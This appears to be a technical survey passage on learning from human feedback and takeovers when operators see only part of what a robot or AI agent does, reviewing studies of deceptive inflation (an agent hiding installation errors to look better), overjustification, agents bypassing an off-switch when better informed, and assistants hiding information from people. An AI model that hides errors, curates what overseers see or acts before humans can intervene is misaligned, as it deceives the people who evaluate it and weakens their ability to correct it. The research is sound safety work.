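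| Agent's behaviour | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Installs only the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF selects the agent that hides its errors, and would do so unless the person were more than 83% sure that a missing message meant a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent makes people overestimate its results more than the best possible policy would, and it gains more apparent reward than that policy. The definition refers only to the person's error and the agent's reward, so it applies whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

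People can also be too suspicious. In a second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation produces no message, but the agent can print a long log that the person would rather not read. If the person doubts that a silent installation took place, the agent prints the log anyway. This is called overjustification: the agent gives up true reward so that people will underestimate its performance less. If the person is very trusting, the agent skips NumPy and still gets credit for installing it.

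Suppose a policy looks best to the person but is not truly best, while a truly best policy does not look best. Lang and colleagues prove that if the observations are deterministic, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. They also trained agents on both examples with a simulated person. The point at which the agents changed their behaviour matched the prediction exactly in the CUDA example and in all but four settings of the NumPy example. These results confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real people make such errors.

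### From comparisons to takeovers

Lang and colleagues studied only comparisons, but the central step in their argument also applies to takeovers. If the operator decides based only on what they observe, two movements that look the same to the operator lead to the same expected number of takeovers, whatever damage each one does. A robot that learns only from takeover penalties therefore has no incentive to choose the safer movement.

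Both failures have counterparts here. Route B corresponds to deceptive inflation, because the operator assumes that nothing goes wrong behind the shelf. Suppose a third route, also hidden, causes damage in only 1% of runs. A suspicious operator takes over in 30% of runs on this route because they can't see the arm. The robot will then prefer route A, with its 5% damage rate, because it is in view. The operator's assumptions about what they can't see can therefore make the robot reckless or needlessly careful, and here the extra caution causes more damage.

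The proof about the two failures does not automatically apply to takeovers. It compares complete runs, whereas a takeover interrupts a run and changes how it ends. Lang and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the full state, which a real robot rarely does.

Takeovers also contain less information than the choices people make in RLHF. The frequency of each choice in RLHF shows how much better one option seemed than another, while a takeover shows only that the situation seemed bad enough to justify the effort. A model like MILE can infer more from the frequency of takeovers if it has the right value for the effort of intervening. But it would infer the advantage that the operator believed their action had, and that belief may be wrong behind the shelf.

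### Modelling what the operator believes

Engineers can interpret an operator's feedback more accurately if they know what the operator can see and what the operator tends to assume about what is out of view. Lang and colleagues show that even perfect knowledge of the operator's beliefs may not be enough to determine the true reward.

Suppose an operator scores each run after it ends. They believe that one run in five behind the shelf breaks something, and they give every such run 8 points. If an undamaged run is worth $g_1$ and a damaged one $g_2$, then

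$$0.8\,g_1 + 0.2\,g_2 = 8 .$$

The values 10 and 0 satisfy this equation, but so do 7 and 12, which would teach the robot to break things. Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty "ambiguity", which exists when some change to the rewards would alter which behaviour is best but leave all the feedback the same.

The researchers tested a version of RLHF that accounts for the person's beliefs in four settings across their two examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, and the adapted version found it in three. In one of those three, the feedback was still ambiguous, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. In the setting where the adapted version failed, a successful CUDA installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the feedback could not rule out a high reward for suppressing them.

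Lang and Forré propose a way to reduce the ambiguity. They consider it unrealistic that people form probabilities over every possible course of events, and assume instead that people judge behaviour by a few features. For the arm, these could be delivery and damage. The operator's score is then

$$R_{\text{delivery}}\times(\text{delivery}) + R_{\text{damage}}\times(\text{damage}),$$

where the amounts in brackets are what the operator believes took place. If the operator gives 10 points to a visible delivery without damage, $R_{\text{delivery}}$ is 10. The score of 8 for a hidden run then implies $10 + 0.2\,R_{\text{damage}} = 8$, so damage is worth −10. The robot can now use its force sensor to work out which hidden runs caused damage, and give those 0 points and the others 10.

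This works because damage means the same thing in front of the shelf and behind it. In general, Lang and Forré show that the feedback is sufficient if the operator's beliefs about the runs they judge cover all the features that matter, in enough different combinations. In their example of a failure, an evaluator overlooks a security flaw in a piece of code. The feedback then gives no information about the value of security, and a program could even infer that flaws are good. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator notices a flaw solves the problem, although the evaluator still misjudges the first piece.

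Knowing what people do *not* care about can also help. Lang and Forré describe a hand that has to press a button on a two-by-two grid. The observer looks from below and cannot tell which row the hand is in. The observer's feedback alone doesn't determine the correct reward, but it does if engineers also assume that the observer doesn't care about the orientation of the scene. Under that assumption, a miss in the hidden direction has the same value as a miss to the side.

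Engineers can use a more detailed model in place of the operator's exact list of features, provided the model can represent the same values and beliefs and its own ambiguity is zero. Lang and Forré suggest building one from large pretrained AI models, but they have not tested the idea.

The engineers' assumptions about the operator's beliefs still have to be approximately right. If the operator expects damage in 10% of hidden runs but the engineers assume 20%, the score of 8 implies that damage is worth −20, and the robot learns only half the proper penalty. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors about beliefs cause only small errors in the reward. They also note that beliefs can differ between people, so a team may need a separate model for each operator.

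### Should a better-informed agent wait for permission?

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) is a simple model of an agent that, unlike the robot discussed so far, can choose whether to let the human intervene. It can act at once and bypass the human, wait and let the human decide, or switch itself off. If the agent is unsure whether its action is good but the human knows, the agent does best to wait.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the agent knows. It still assumes that the human and the agent want the same outcome, the human is perfectly rational, the agent can ask without penalty, and there is only one decision.

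In the main example, an assistant has code that deletes files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the payoff from running the code.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

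If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. The human's best rule is then to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. The assistant then bypasses the human half the time, even though they have the same goal and the human makes no mistakes.

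Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait without loss if the human observes everything relevant that the assistant observes. If the assistant instead observes everything relevant that the human observes, it never needs to wait. A robot arm with a force sensor may be close to the second case when its operator has a poor view. The robot could then have a reason to act before anyone can stop it, even if it shares its operator's goals perfectly.

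This result assumes an ideal assistant that has worked out the best strategy together with its human. The robots described earlier learn from takeovers and do not reason about whether to allow them. The model also leaves out the main argument for letting operators stop a robot, which is that the robot's goals may be wrong.

### When an agent limits what people see

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that can also change what the human observes. Again, the human and the assistant have the same goal, and each may have private information. An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effects and given the human more information.

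Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions and will install one of them. The assistant can tell which versions are compatible with the other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. If the list has five versions and two are compatible, a person who picks at random will get a compatible one 40% of the time. If the assistant hides the three incompatible versions, the person will always get a compatible one. The best strategy therefore requires the assistant to hide true information.

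The assistant has no reason to hide the entries if it can tell the person which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that at least one optimal strategy involves no such interference if the assistant can communicate without limit to the person, or if it has no private information. They add that real messages take time and that people may misunderstand them, so the problem could still arise in practice.

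A robot that blocks the camera with its arm might therefore be exploiting a blind spot, like the agent that hides its errors, or it might be steering the operator towards a good decision. The operator cannot tell which from the blocked view. If engineers give the robot a direct way to report what its sensors detect, it no longer has a helpful reason to block the camera.

### Giving the operator the sensor data

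The operator could be given the robot's sensor data. For the two routes, this would work if the operator noticed every impact on the force display. They would then take over in 20% of runs on route B and 5% on route A, and the robot would choose correctly. Even an imperfect display could be enough. If the operator noticed only half the damage on route B, they would take over in 10% of runs there, still twice as often as on route A.

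Theory supports giving the operator the robot's data when the data are complete and the operator can use them. Garber and colleagues show that an assistant that can pass on its entire observation can always wait for the human's decision without loss. The effects of giving the human only some additional information are less predictable. In a variant of their file example, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the human sees only the first digit, the assistant always waits. When the human sees the full number, the average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.33 for both players, but the best assistant waits for the human's decision only half the time. Extra information can even lower the payoff if the human ignores what the assistant's request implies.

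An operator can pay attention to only some of what the sensors record. The drone policy of Goecks and colleagues received about 150 numbers per second, more than anyone can read while flying a drone. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) treats a lack of time like a missing sensor, because in both cases the person judges only part of what happened.

A shorter display may therefore work better than a complete one. Emmons and colleagues model a person choosing between two settings for a command. The better setting is worth 1 or 7 points, and the other is worth nothing. A full manual lists the values, while a summary only identifies the better setting. The person makes more mistakes when the options seem closer in value. With the manual, they choose wrongly 27% of the time when they see that only 1 point is at stake. With the summary, they know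 only that the better setting is worth 4 points on average, and they choose wrongly 2% of the time. They earn an average of 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The difference is small and comes from an assumed formula for human error, not from measurements of people.

Reaction time also limits what an operator can prevent. If a glass breaks 0.1 seconds after the force starts to rise, an operator who needs 0.2 seconds to take control will be too late, even if they are watching the display. The takeover would still serve as a penalty, but the operator's actions would not be a correction worth copying.

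Experiments with people suggest that these limits matter, although none tested a sensor display. In the GAINS study, the two operators' timing was inconsistent, which suggests that people don't reliably react promptly to an event on the screen. A force display might have helped the operators who couldn't see the USB connector well.

A program can prevent some dangers without human judgement. If engineers know that glass breaks above a certain force, the program can stop the arm at that limit and reduce the agent's reward for reaching it. HIL-SERL's low-level controller keeps contact forces safe in a similar way. People are still needed when whether a reading is dangerous depends on the situation. For example, a force that is harmless to a tin can ruin a pear.

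For those cases, someone can review the data after the run, without time pressure. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements based on a partial view with a few expensive ones based on a full view. On route B, 18 of every 98 silent runs involve damage. If a reviewer checks 15 silent runs at random, with the force recordings, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them shows damage. After about 100 checks, the reviewer can estimate the total damage rate as

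$$0.02 + 0.98\times 0.184 \approx 0.20 ,$$

with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is accurate enough to show that route B is worse than route A. The engineers can then relabel the damaging runs before the robot trains on them.

Rare damage is harder to find with random checks. If it occurs in one of every 1,000 silent runs, the reviewer needs to check about 3,000 of them for the same 95% chance of finding a case. Reviewing the runs with the highest recorded forces first would be faster, provided the damage shows up as a high force.

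## Which disagreements more data can remove

A reviewer who checks more silent runs gets closer to the true damage rate, because each check compares the operator's silence with what the sensors recorded. Collecting more takeovers only brings the robot closer to its operators' average behaviour. If they took over in half of the passes by the storeroom doorway, the robot still can't tell from a longer log whether the takeovers depended on chance, on who was on duty, or on something its camera did not record.

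### The person on duty as a hidden variable

If the log doesn't record the operator's identity $k$, then $k$ is a hidden variable, like the hazard $h$. The proof that a copying policy reproduces the operator's average behaviour therefore also works with $k$ in place of $h$, and the average weights each operator by their share of the shifts.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats both mismatches as "hidden context", its term for any information that affects people's feedback but does not reach the model that learns from that feedback. Its examples include who gave the feedback and facts that only that person can observe.

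The two kinds of hidden variable, the operator's identity and a person in the storeroom, have different effects once the robot works alone. No operator is on duty then, so the robot cannot be wrong about who is on duty, but a person in the storeroom is still there. By the causal criterion, a hidden person who can get hurt prevents a learner from matching the team's average results, whereas a hidden operator identity does not, as long as it affects only the operator's action and the rota is unrelated to the hazards.

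### Splitting the variance at one doorway

Suppose that in half of the robot's passes, someone is about to step out of the storeroom. A strict operator and a lenient one each work half the shifts, and the hazard is equally common for both. The robot's camera records the same doorway every time. The table gives the probability of a takeover.

| | Someone is coming | Nobody is coming |
|---|---|---|
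| Strict operator | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Lenient operator | 0.6 | 0 |

The average is 0.5. If a takeover counts as 1 and silence as 0, the variance of the label is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. Write $p$ for the probability in the table. The variance then splits into

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[p\mid h]\big)}_{\text{scene: }0.09}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[p\mid k]\big)}_{\text{operator: }0.04}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]}_{\text{chance: }0.12}=0.25 .$$

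The takeover rate is 0.8 when someone is coming and 0.2 otherwise. Each of these is 0.3 away from the average, which gives a variance of $0.3^2=0.09$. The strict operator's rate is 0.7 and the lenient operator's is 0.3, each 0.2 from the average, which gives 0.04. The rest of the variance is chance, so the learner could not predict every takeover even given the scene and the operator.

Repetition removes only the chance part of the variance. If engineers could show each pass to the same operator $m$ times and average the answers, the variance would be $0.13+0.12/m$. That is 0.16 for four repetitions and 0.14 for twelve, and it never falls below 0.13. The learner needs other information to reduce it further.

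| What the learner receives besides the image | Takeover rates it can predict | Variance left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.25 |
| The operator's name | 70% or 30% | 0.21 |
| A sensor reading that shows whether someone is coming | 80% or 20% | 0.16 |
| Both | 100%, 60%, 40% or 0% | 0.12 |

A robot that copies operators needs both their names and the sensor to match the strict operator, who never missed a person stepping out. Names let engineers choose whose standard the robot follows, but without the sensor it can't detect the hazard. If it copies only the strict operator, it brakes at random in 70% of passes and so fails to brake for 30% of the people who step out. With the sensor but no names, it copies both operators and misses 20%.

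A scene can be seriously dangerous even if it contributes little to the variance, because the variance measures how much the labels differ, not how much harm the hazard does. If someone were coming in only one pass in 1,000, the scene would contribute about 0.0004.

The split also depends on the rota. Suppose the strict operator works the busy hours, so that someone is coming in 80% of the strict operator's passes and 20% of the lenient operator's. Their takeover rates become 88% and 12%, and the names now appear to explain 0.14 of the variance, more than three times as much as before. An engineer would overestimate how much the two people disagree, because almost half of the gap between their rates comes from the difference in storeroom traffic. More weeks of data on the same rota would not correct this error, but assigning the shifts at random would.

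In this example, the operators differ in the same way whether or not someone is coming. In practice, two operators may differ because they stand in different places. Suppose one can see into the storeroom and takes over exactly when someone is coming, while the other can't see in and takes over half the time. Both take over 50% of the time, so knowing only which operator was on duty doesn't help predict a takeover. The difference appears only when the log also records whether someone was coming, so engineers who study the people and the sensors separately could miss it.

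### What pooled judgements converge to

Siththaranjan and colleagues ask what a learner ends up with if it has unlimited data but never receives the hidden context. They prove that in RLHF, the program that works out scores from people's comparisons ranks the alternatives by their Borda count, which is named after a voting rule:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}P(a\text{ wins against }b).$$

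Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of alternatives, and an alternative counts as winning half the time against itself. The Borda count records how often an alternative wins but not by how much.

In the earlier example of the quieter corridor, someone was coming in one pass out of ten, and the penalty was 1 for a stop and 100 for a collision. Suppose reviewers who know what was in the storeroom compare "drive on" with "stop". They prefer driving on in 90% of the comparisons, so the program gives it the higher score, even though its average penalty is 10 and the penalty for stopping is 1. More comparisons would only increase the program's confidence in this wrong ranking.

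Processing the same comparisons differently cannot reliably fix this. If the penalty for a collision were 5 instead of 100, driving on would have an average penalty of 0.5 and would be the better choice, yet the reviewers would give the same answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic algorithm that receives only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value.

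They also prove that pooling the data still gives the ranking by average value, apart from some unusual distributions, if the hidden context adds random variation that is independent and has the same distribution for every alternative. A reviewer's momentary slips may meet this condition, but the storeroom case does not, because a person behind the door changes the value of driving on far more than the value of stopping.

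The Borda result does not apply directly to takeovers, because an operator judges one movement instead of comparing two, and the log records only whether the operator took over. Another result in the paper is a closer match. It shows that a learner that fits numerical ratings by least squares converges to their average. If a takeover is rated 1 and no takeover is rated 0, the output of a blocker trained this way converges to the takeover rate.

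Missing severity is still a problem here, however, because a learner can average severity only if someone records it, for example with grades like those that Zhu and colleagues collected.

Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters under the Borda count can gain by misreporting their preferences, and operators can do the same with takeovers. A blocker that stops the robot wherever the pooled takeover rate exceeds 0.6 would let it pass the busy storeroom, where the two operators' pooled rate is 0.5. The strict operator could raise that rate to 0.65 by taking over on every pass, and the blocker would then stop the robot there each time.

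The researchers propose detecting hidden context with distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each alternative. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers. Some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, but the program's data did not include which question each rater had answered. In one version of the method, the answers' text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The drop showed that the combined data mixed different standards.

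The method can also make a system more careful. The researchers tested it on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary scoring program scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of them. A program that used the low end of each answer's score range did so for 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Like GAINS, the method avoids options on which the data disagree but does not identify the cause of the disagreement.

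A wide range is even harder to interpret for takeovers, because a yes-or-no label with an average of 0.5 always has a variance of 0.25, whether the labels vary because of the scene, the operator or chance. Engineers can separate these causes only if they record more than the label or repeat the same situation.

### Many ways to avoid a takeover

Even a perfect estimate of the takeover probability for every action in every state might not determine what the robot should do, because very different behaviours can avoid takeovers equally well.

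Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, explain this with a geometric picture. For each policy, let $d(s,a)$ be the share of time that the robot spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability of an intervention, the policy's intervention rate is

$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

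The lists of shares that some policy can produce form a polytope, a solid with flat sides and corners. The intervention rate is a weighted sum of the shares, so the policies that minimise it occupy a corner, an edge or a whole flat side. If the operator objects to every departure from the best action, this region is a single corner, and an agent can learn the whole task by avoiding interventions. The region is large when the operator objects only to a single bad move, and more interventions from that operator will not shrink it.

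Pronovost and colleagues call an intervention strategy informative if the region contains no large differences in true reward. They prove that if the best and worst policies in the region differ by at most $\epsilon$, every policy there is within $\epsilon$ of the best. If the region contains more than one behaviour, every fixed rule for choosing between behaviours fails on some task.

RLIF, which learns from takeover penalties alone, tends to choose the most random behaviour in the region. The researchers propose a method called RIFT, which starts from an existing policy $\pi_0$ and stays close to it. It maximises the expected value of

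$$\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\Vert\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big),$$

where the second term measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the old ones, and $\omega$ is a small weight. Suppose a spacecraft has one decision to make, and the old policy lands gently with a probability of 60%, hovers with 10% and dives with 30%. The operator stops every dive. With a very small $\omega$, RIFT removes the dive and keeps the proportions of the rest, so the craft lands in 86% of attempts and hovers in 14%. RLIF has no reason to prefer landing, so it would choose each half the time.

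The experiments used emergency stops, which end an attempt without showing the robot what to do instead. The supervisor was a program trained to do the task well, and the old policies had copied its demonstrations. In a lunar landing game, one version of the supervisor stopped the craft only when it descended too fast near the ground. RIFT learned to land, but RLIF learned to stay away from the ground and never landed properly.

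The researchers also delayed the stops by a fixed number of steps. The table gives success rates with nobody intervening.

| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

RIFT also coped with random errors. When the supervisor missed 99% of the moments when the robot should have been stopped, RIFT succeeded in 95% of attempts and RLIF in 20%. False alarms did more damage because they end attempts early and hide what would have happened next. When they interrupted 99% of otherwise good attempts, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's.

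The old policy has to contain information that the stops do not. When Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy that had learned only from the intervention penalty, RIFT barely changed the policy's success rate of nearly 50%. In another test, the supervisor reacted only to the craft's horizontal movement. RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground, which these stops did not cover.

If the training program treats an emergency stop as the true end of the task, the robot loses all later reward and learns to avoid stops even when the explicit penalty is zero. In a test with no penalty, this made the success rate collapse. RIFT therefore counts the value the robot could still have earned after the stop.

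These results show that prior knowledge can make up for vague, late or randomly wrong stops. They do not cover either mismatch, because a single program with access to the full state supervised each robot. At the storeroom doorway, the robot can avoid takeovers only by braking on every pass. If $\omega$ is small, RIFT would learn to brake every time, which would make the robot safe but slow, and further passes would not make it faster.

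Adding operators can help where more data from one operator cannot. As long as some behaviour suits the whole team, each new operator can only narrow the set of acceptable behaviours. For example, an operator who objects to hovering would leave landing as the only option. But a new operator who misses the same danger as the others adds no information about it.

### Corrections that no known goal explains

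A robot can sometimes detect that its description of the task leaves something out. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied an arm that assumes people care about a short list of features, such as the distance between a cup and a laptop. The arm tries to work out how much weight the person gives each feature. It assumes that the probability of a movement is proportional to

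$$e^{-\beta\, C_\theta(\text{movement})},$$

where $C_\theta$ is the cost of the movement under the weights $\theta$, and $\beta$ measures how closely people's movements follow those weights. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues let the robot estimate it together with the weights. If some set of weights makes the person's movement look sensible, $\beta$ comes out high. If the movement looks like guesswork under every set, $\beta$ comes out low, and the robot should conclude that it may not know what the person wants.

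Twelve people guided the robot's arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, a feature on the robot's list, the robot had high confidence in the correct explanation for ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the list, confidence was low for every explanation, and it fell further when the robot used all twelve demonstrations together.

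More data also helped when people demonstrated a known feature clumsily. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most participants lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured moving it down at once. A single demonstration was consistent with several explanations, but all twelve together were enough to identify the right one.

However, the robot can draw the wrong conclusion from a coincidence. When the person started in a different position, some of the paths that avoided their body also avoided the laptop. After one such demonstration, the robot was highly confident that the person cared about the laptop. Adding the other participants' paths, some of which did not avoid the laptop, lowered its confidence. Repeating the misleading path would not have helped, because the robot needs situations in which avoiding the body and avoiding the laptop require different movements.

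For corrections during a task, Bobu and colleagues use a faster estimate. The robot works out the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the person's actual push $u_H$. It then sets

$$\hat\beta=\frac{n}{2\lambda\,\big(\lVert u_H\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight that people place on effort. Suppose someone pushes with a force of 5 units to bring the cup closer to the table. If 4.9 units would have been enough, the difference in the brackets is about 1. If 1 unit would have been enough, the difference is 24, so confidence is about 24 times lower. Most of that push probably had another purpose, such as turning the cup upright. The lower the confidence, the less the robot changes its weights.

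Another twelve people tested this in a user study. When they corrected something the robot had no feature for, the method left the robot's behaviour significantly closer to what they had been asked to teach than a method with fixed confidence did, and they reported fewer unwanted changes. When the robot had the feature, the two methods performed about equally well. The new method did not teach the robot the missing feature, and participants did not rate its understanding of the task or its success significantly higher.

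The study covers missing features but not missing sensors, because Bobu and colleagues assume the robot has the positions of all objects and people. Low confidence could still point to a mismatch at the storeroom, since nothing in the robot's images explains the sudden braking. But low confidence does not identify the cause. Suppose one operator wants the cup close to the table and another wants it high above. No single set of weights explains both preferences, so fitting their pooled log gives low confidence even though the robot has the relevant feature. If confidence rises when engineers fit each person's data separately, the people disagree. If it stays low, the robot may lack a feature or a sensor, or the person may be very inconsistent.

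Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could ignore corrections it can't explain, or stop and ask. Ignoring them is reasonable when someone bumps the arm by accident. It would be dangerous at the doorway, where braking protects people even though the robot can't explain it. There the robot should obey the operator and ask for the reason later.

### Four tests for the cause

Engineers can estimate the three parts of the variance by replaying recorded passes. First, they show one operator the same clip many times. Differences between the answers are chance, or at least variation within one person, like the uneven timing in the GAINS study. On a pass with nobody coming, the strict operator would say "take over" in about 40% of viewings, and 25 viewings would give an estimate of that rate with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

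They then show the clip to several people. If their average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the operators disagree, and the log should record each operator's name. Finally, they choose passes that look the same to the robot but differ in what is in the storeroom, and show them to the same operator. If the answers change with the contents of the storeroom, the robot needs another sensor, or has to slow down and look. The clips must show what the operator would have seen from the corridor, so the engineers need an additional camera, because the robot's own camera wouldn't record the difference.

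Another test restricts the operator to the robot's view. If the operator can no longer tell the passes apart, the takeover rate becomes the same with and without someone in the storeroom, and the example's gap between 80% and 20% disappears. The total variance may not change, because it remains 0.25 as long as operators take over half the time. Engineers should therefore check whether takeovers still depend on whether the hazard is present, not whether operators agree more. They also have to keep the operator from learning relevant information beforehand, because such knowledge made the shared view almost useless in AgiBot's arm-selection experiment. Engineers should run this test in a simulator or on recorded clips, because an operator with a restricted view cannot protect anyone.

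To find out whether a robot has learned one team's habits, engineers can leave one operator's data out of training and try to predict that person's takeovers. Holding out random steps doesn't test this, because the same people appear in the training and test data. A predictor trained only on the strict operator predicts a takeover rate of 70% at the doorway. On the lenient operator's passes, its average squared error would be 0.37, compared with 0.21 for a predictor that uses the lenient operator's actual rate. A large increase in error means that the new person behaves differently, because they have different standards or see different things. The data that Korkmaz and Bıyık collected from ten people would suit this test. A small increase is only weak evidence of safety, because everyone on the team may overlook the same danger.

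None of these tests measures accidents, so engineers also have to run the robot with nobody intervening. Pronovost and colleagues did this in all their experiments and measured the intervention rate separately. When the intervention rate is low, a low success rate means the robot is behaving like the hovering spacecraft, while damage suggests that the operators missed something. Engineers can detect the second problem only if a sensor or a reviewer records the damage.

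Engineers should stage rare hazards instead of waiting for them. They could push a padded dummy through the doorway 20 times. A robot that copied the strict operator would hit the dummy about six times, and its chance of missing it every time would be less than one in 1,000. The result would show that the robot is unsafe, and the replays would show whether names, sensors or more repetitions could help.

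### Changing the people and the view together

No published experiment appears to vary both who supervises a robot and what that person can see. AgiBot's team varied the operator's view and the MIND MELD study compared people, but neither did both.

*I3L* (2026) reports one of the few direct comparisons of operators. Three people with different amounts of experience each corrected a robot arm hanging up mugs, in three rounds of 25 attempts. The share of time under human control, counted from the start of training, fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for the first person, from 34.6% to 19.9% for the second, and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. The method therefore reduced the work for all three, but the data do not show whether the second person's share was higher because they were stricter, took longer to finish a correction, or supervised a robot that made more mistakes. The study did not vary what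 the operators could see.

An experiment on both mismatches would need at least four logs, one for each combination of operators (one or several) and view (full or only the robot's). Engineers would train a robot on each log, using the same method and the same amount of data, then stage the same hazards for every robot with nobody intervening. The experiment would need more than two or three operators, since one unusual person could otherwise determine the result.

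The doorway example suggests that restricting the operators' view can improve the data only if they are allowed to respond by slowing down and turning the camera towards the storeroom before they decide. If they guess instead, and keep taking over in half of the passes, a robot that copies them learns the same policy as before and hits just as many people.
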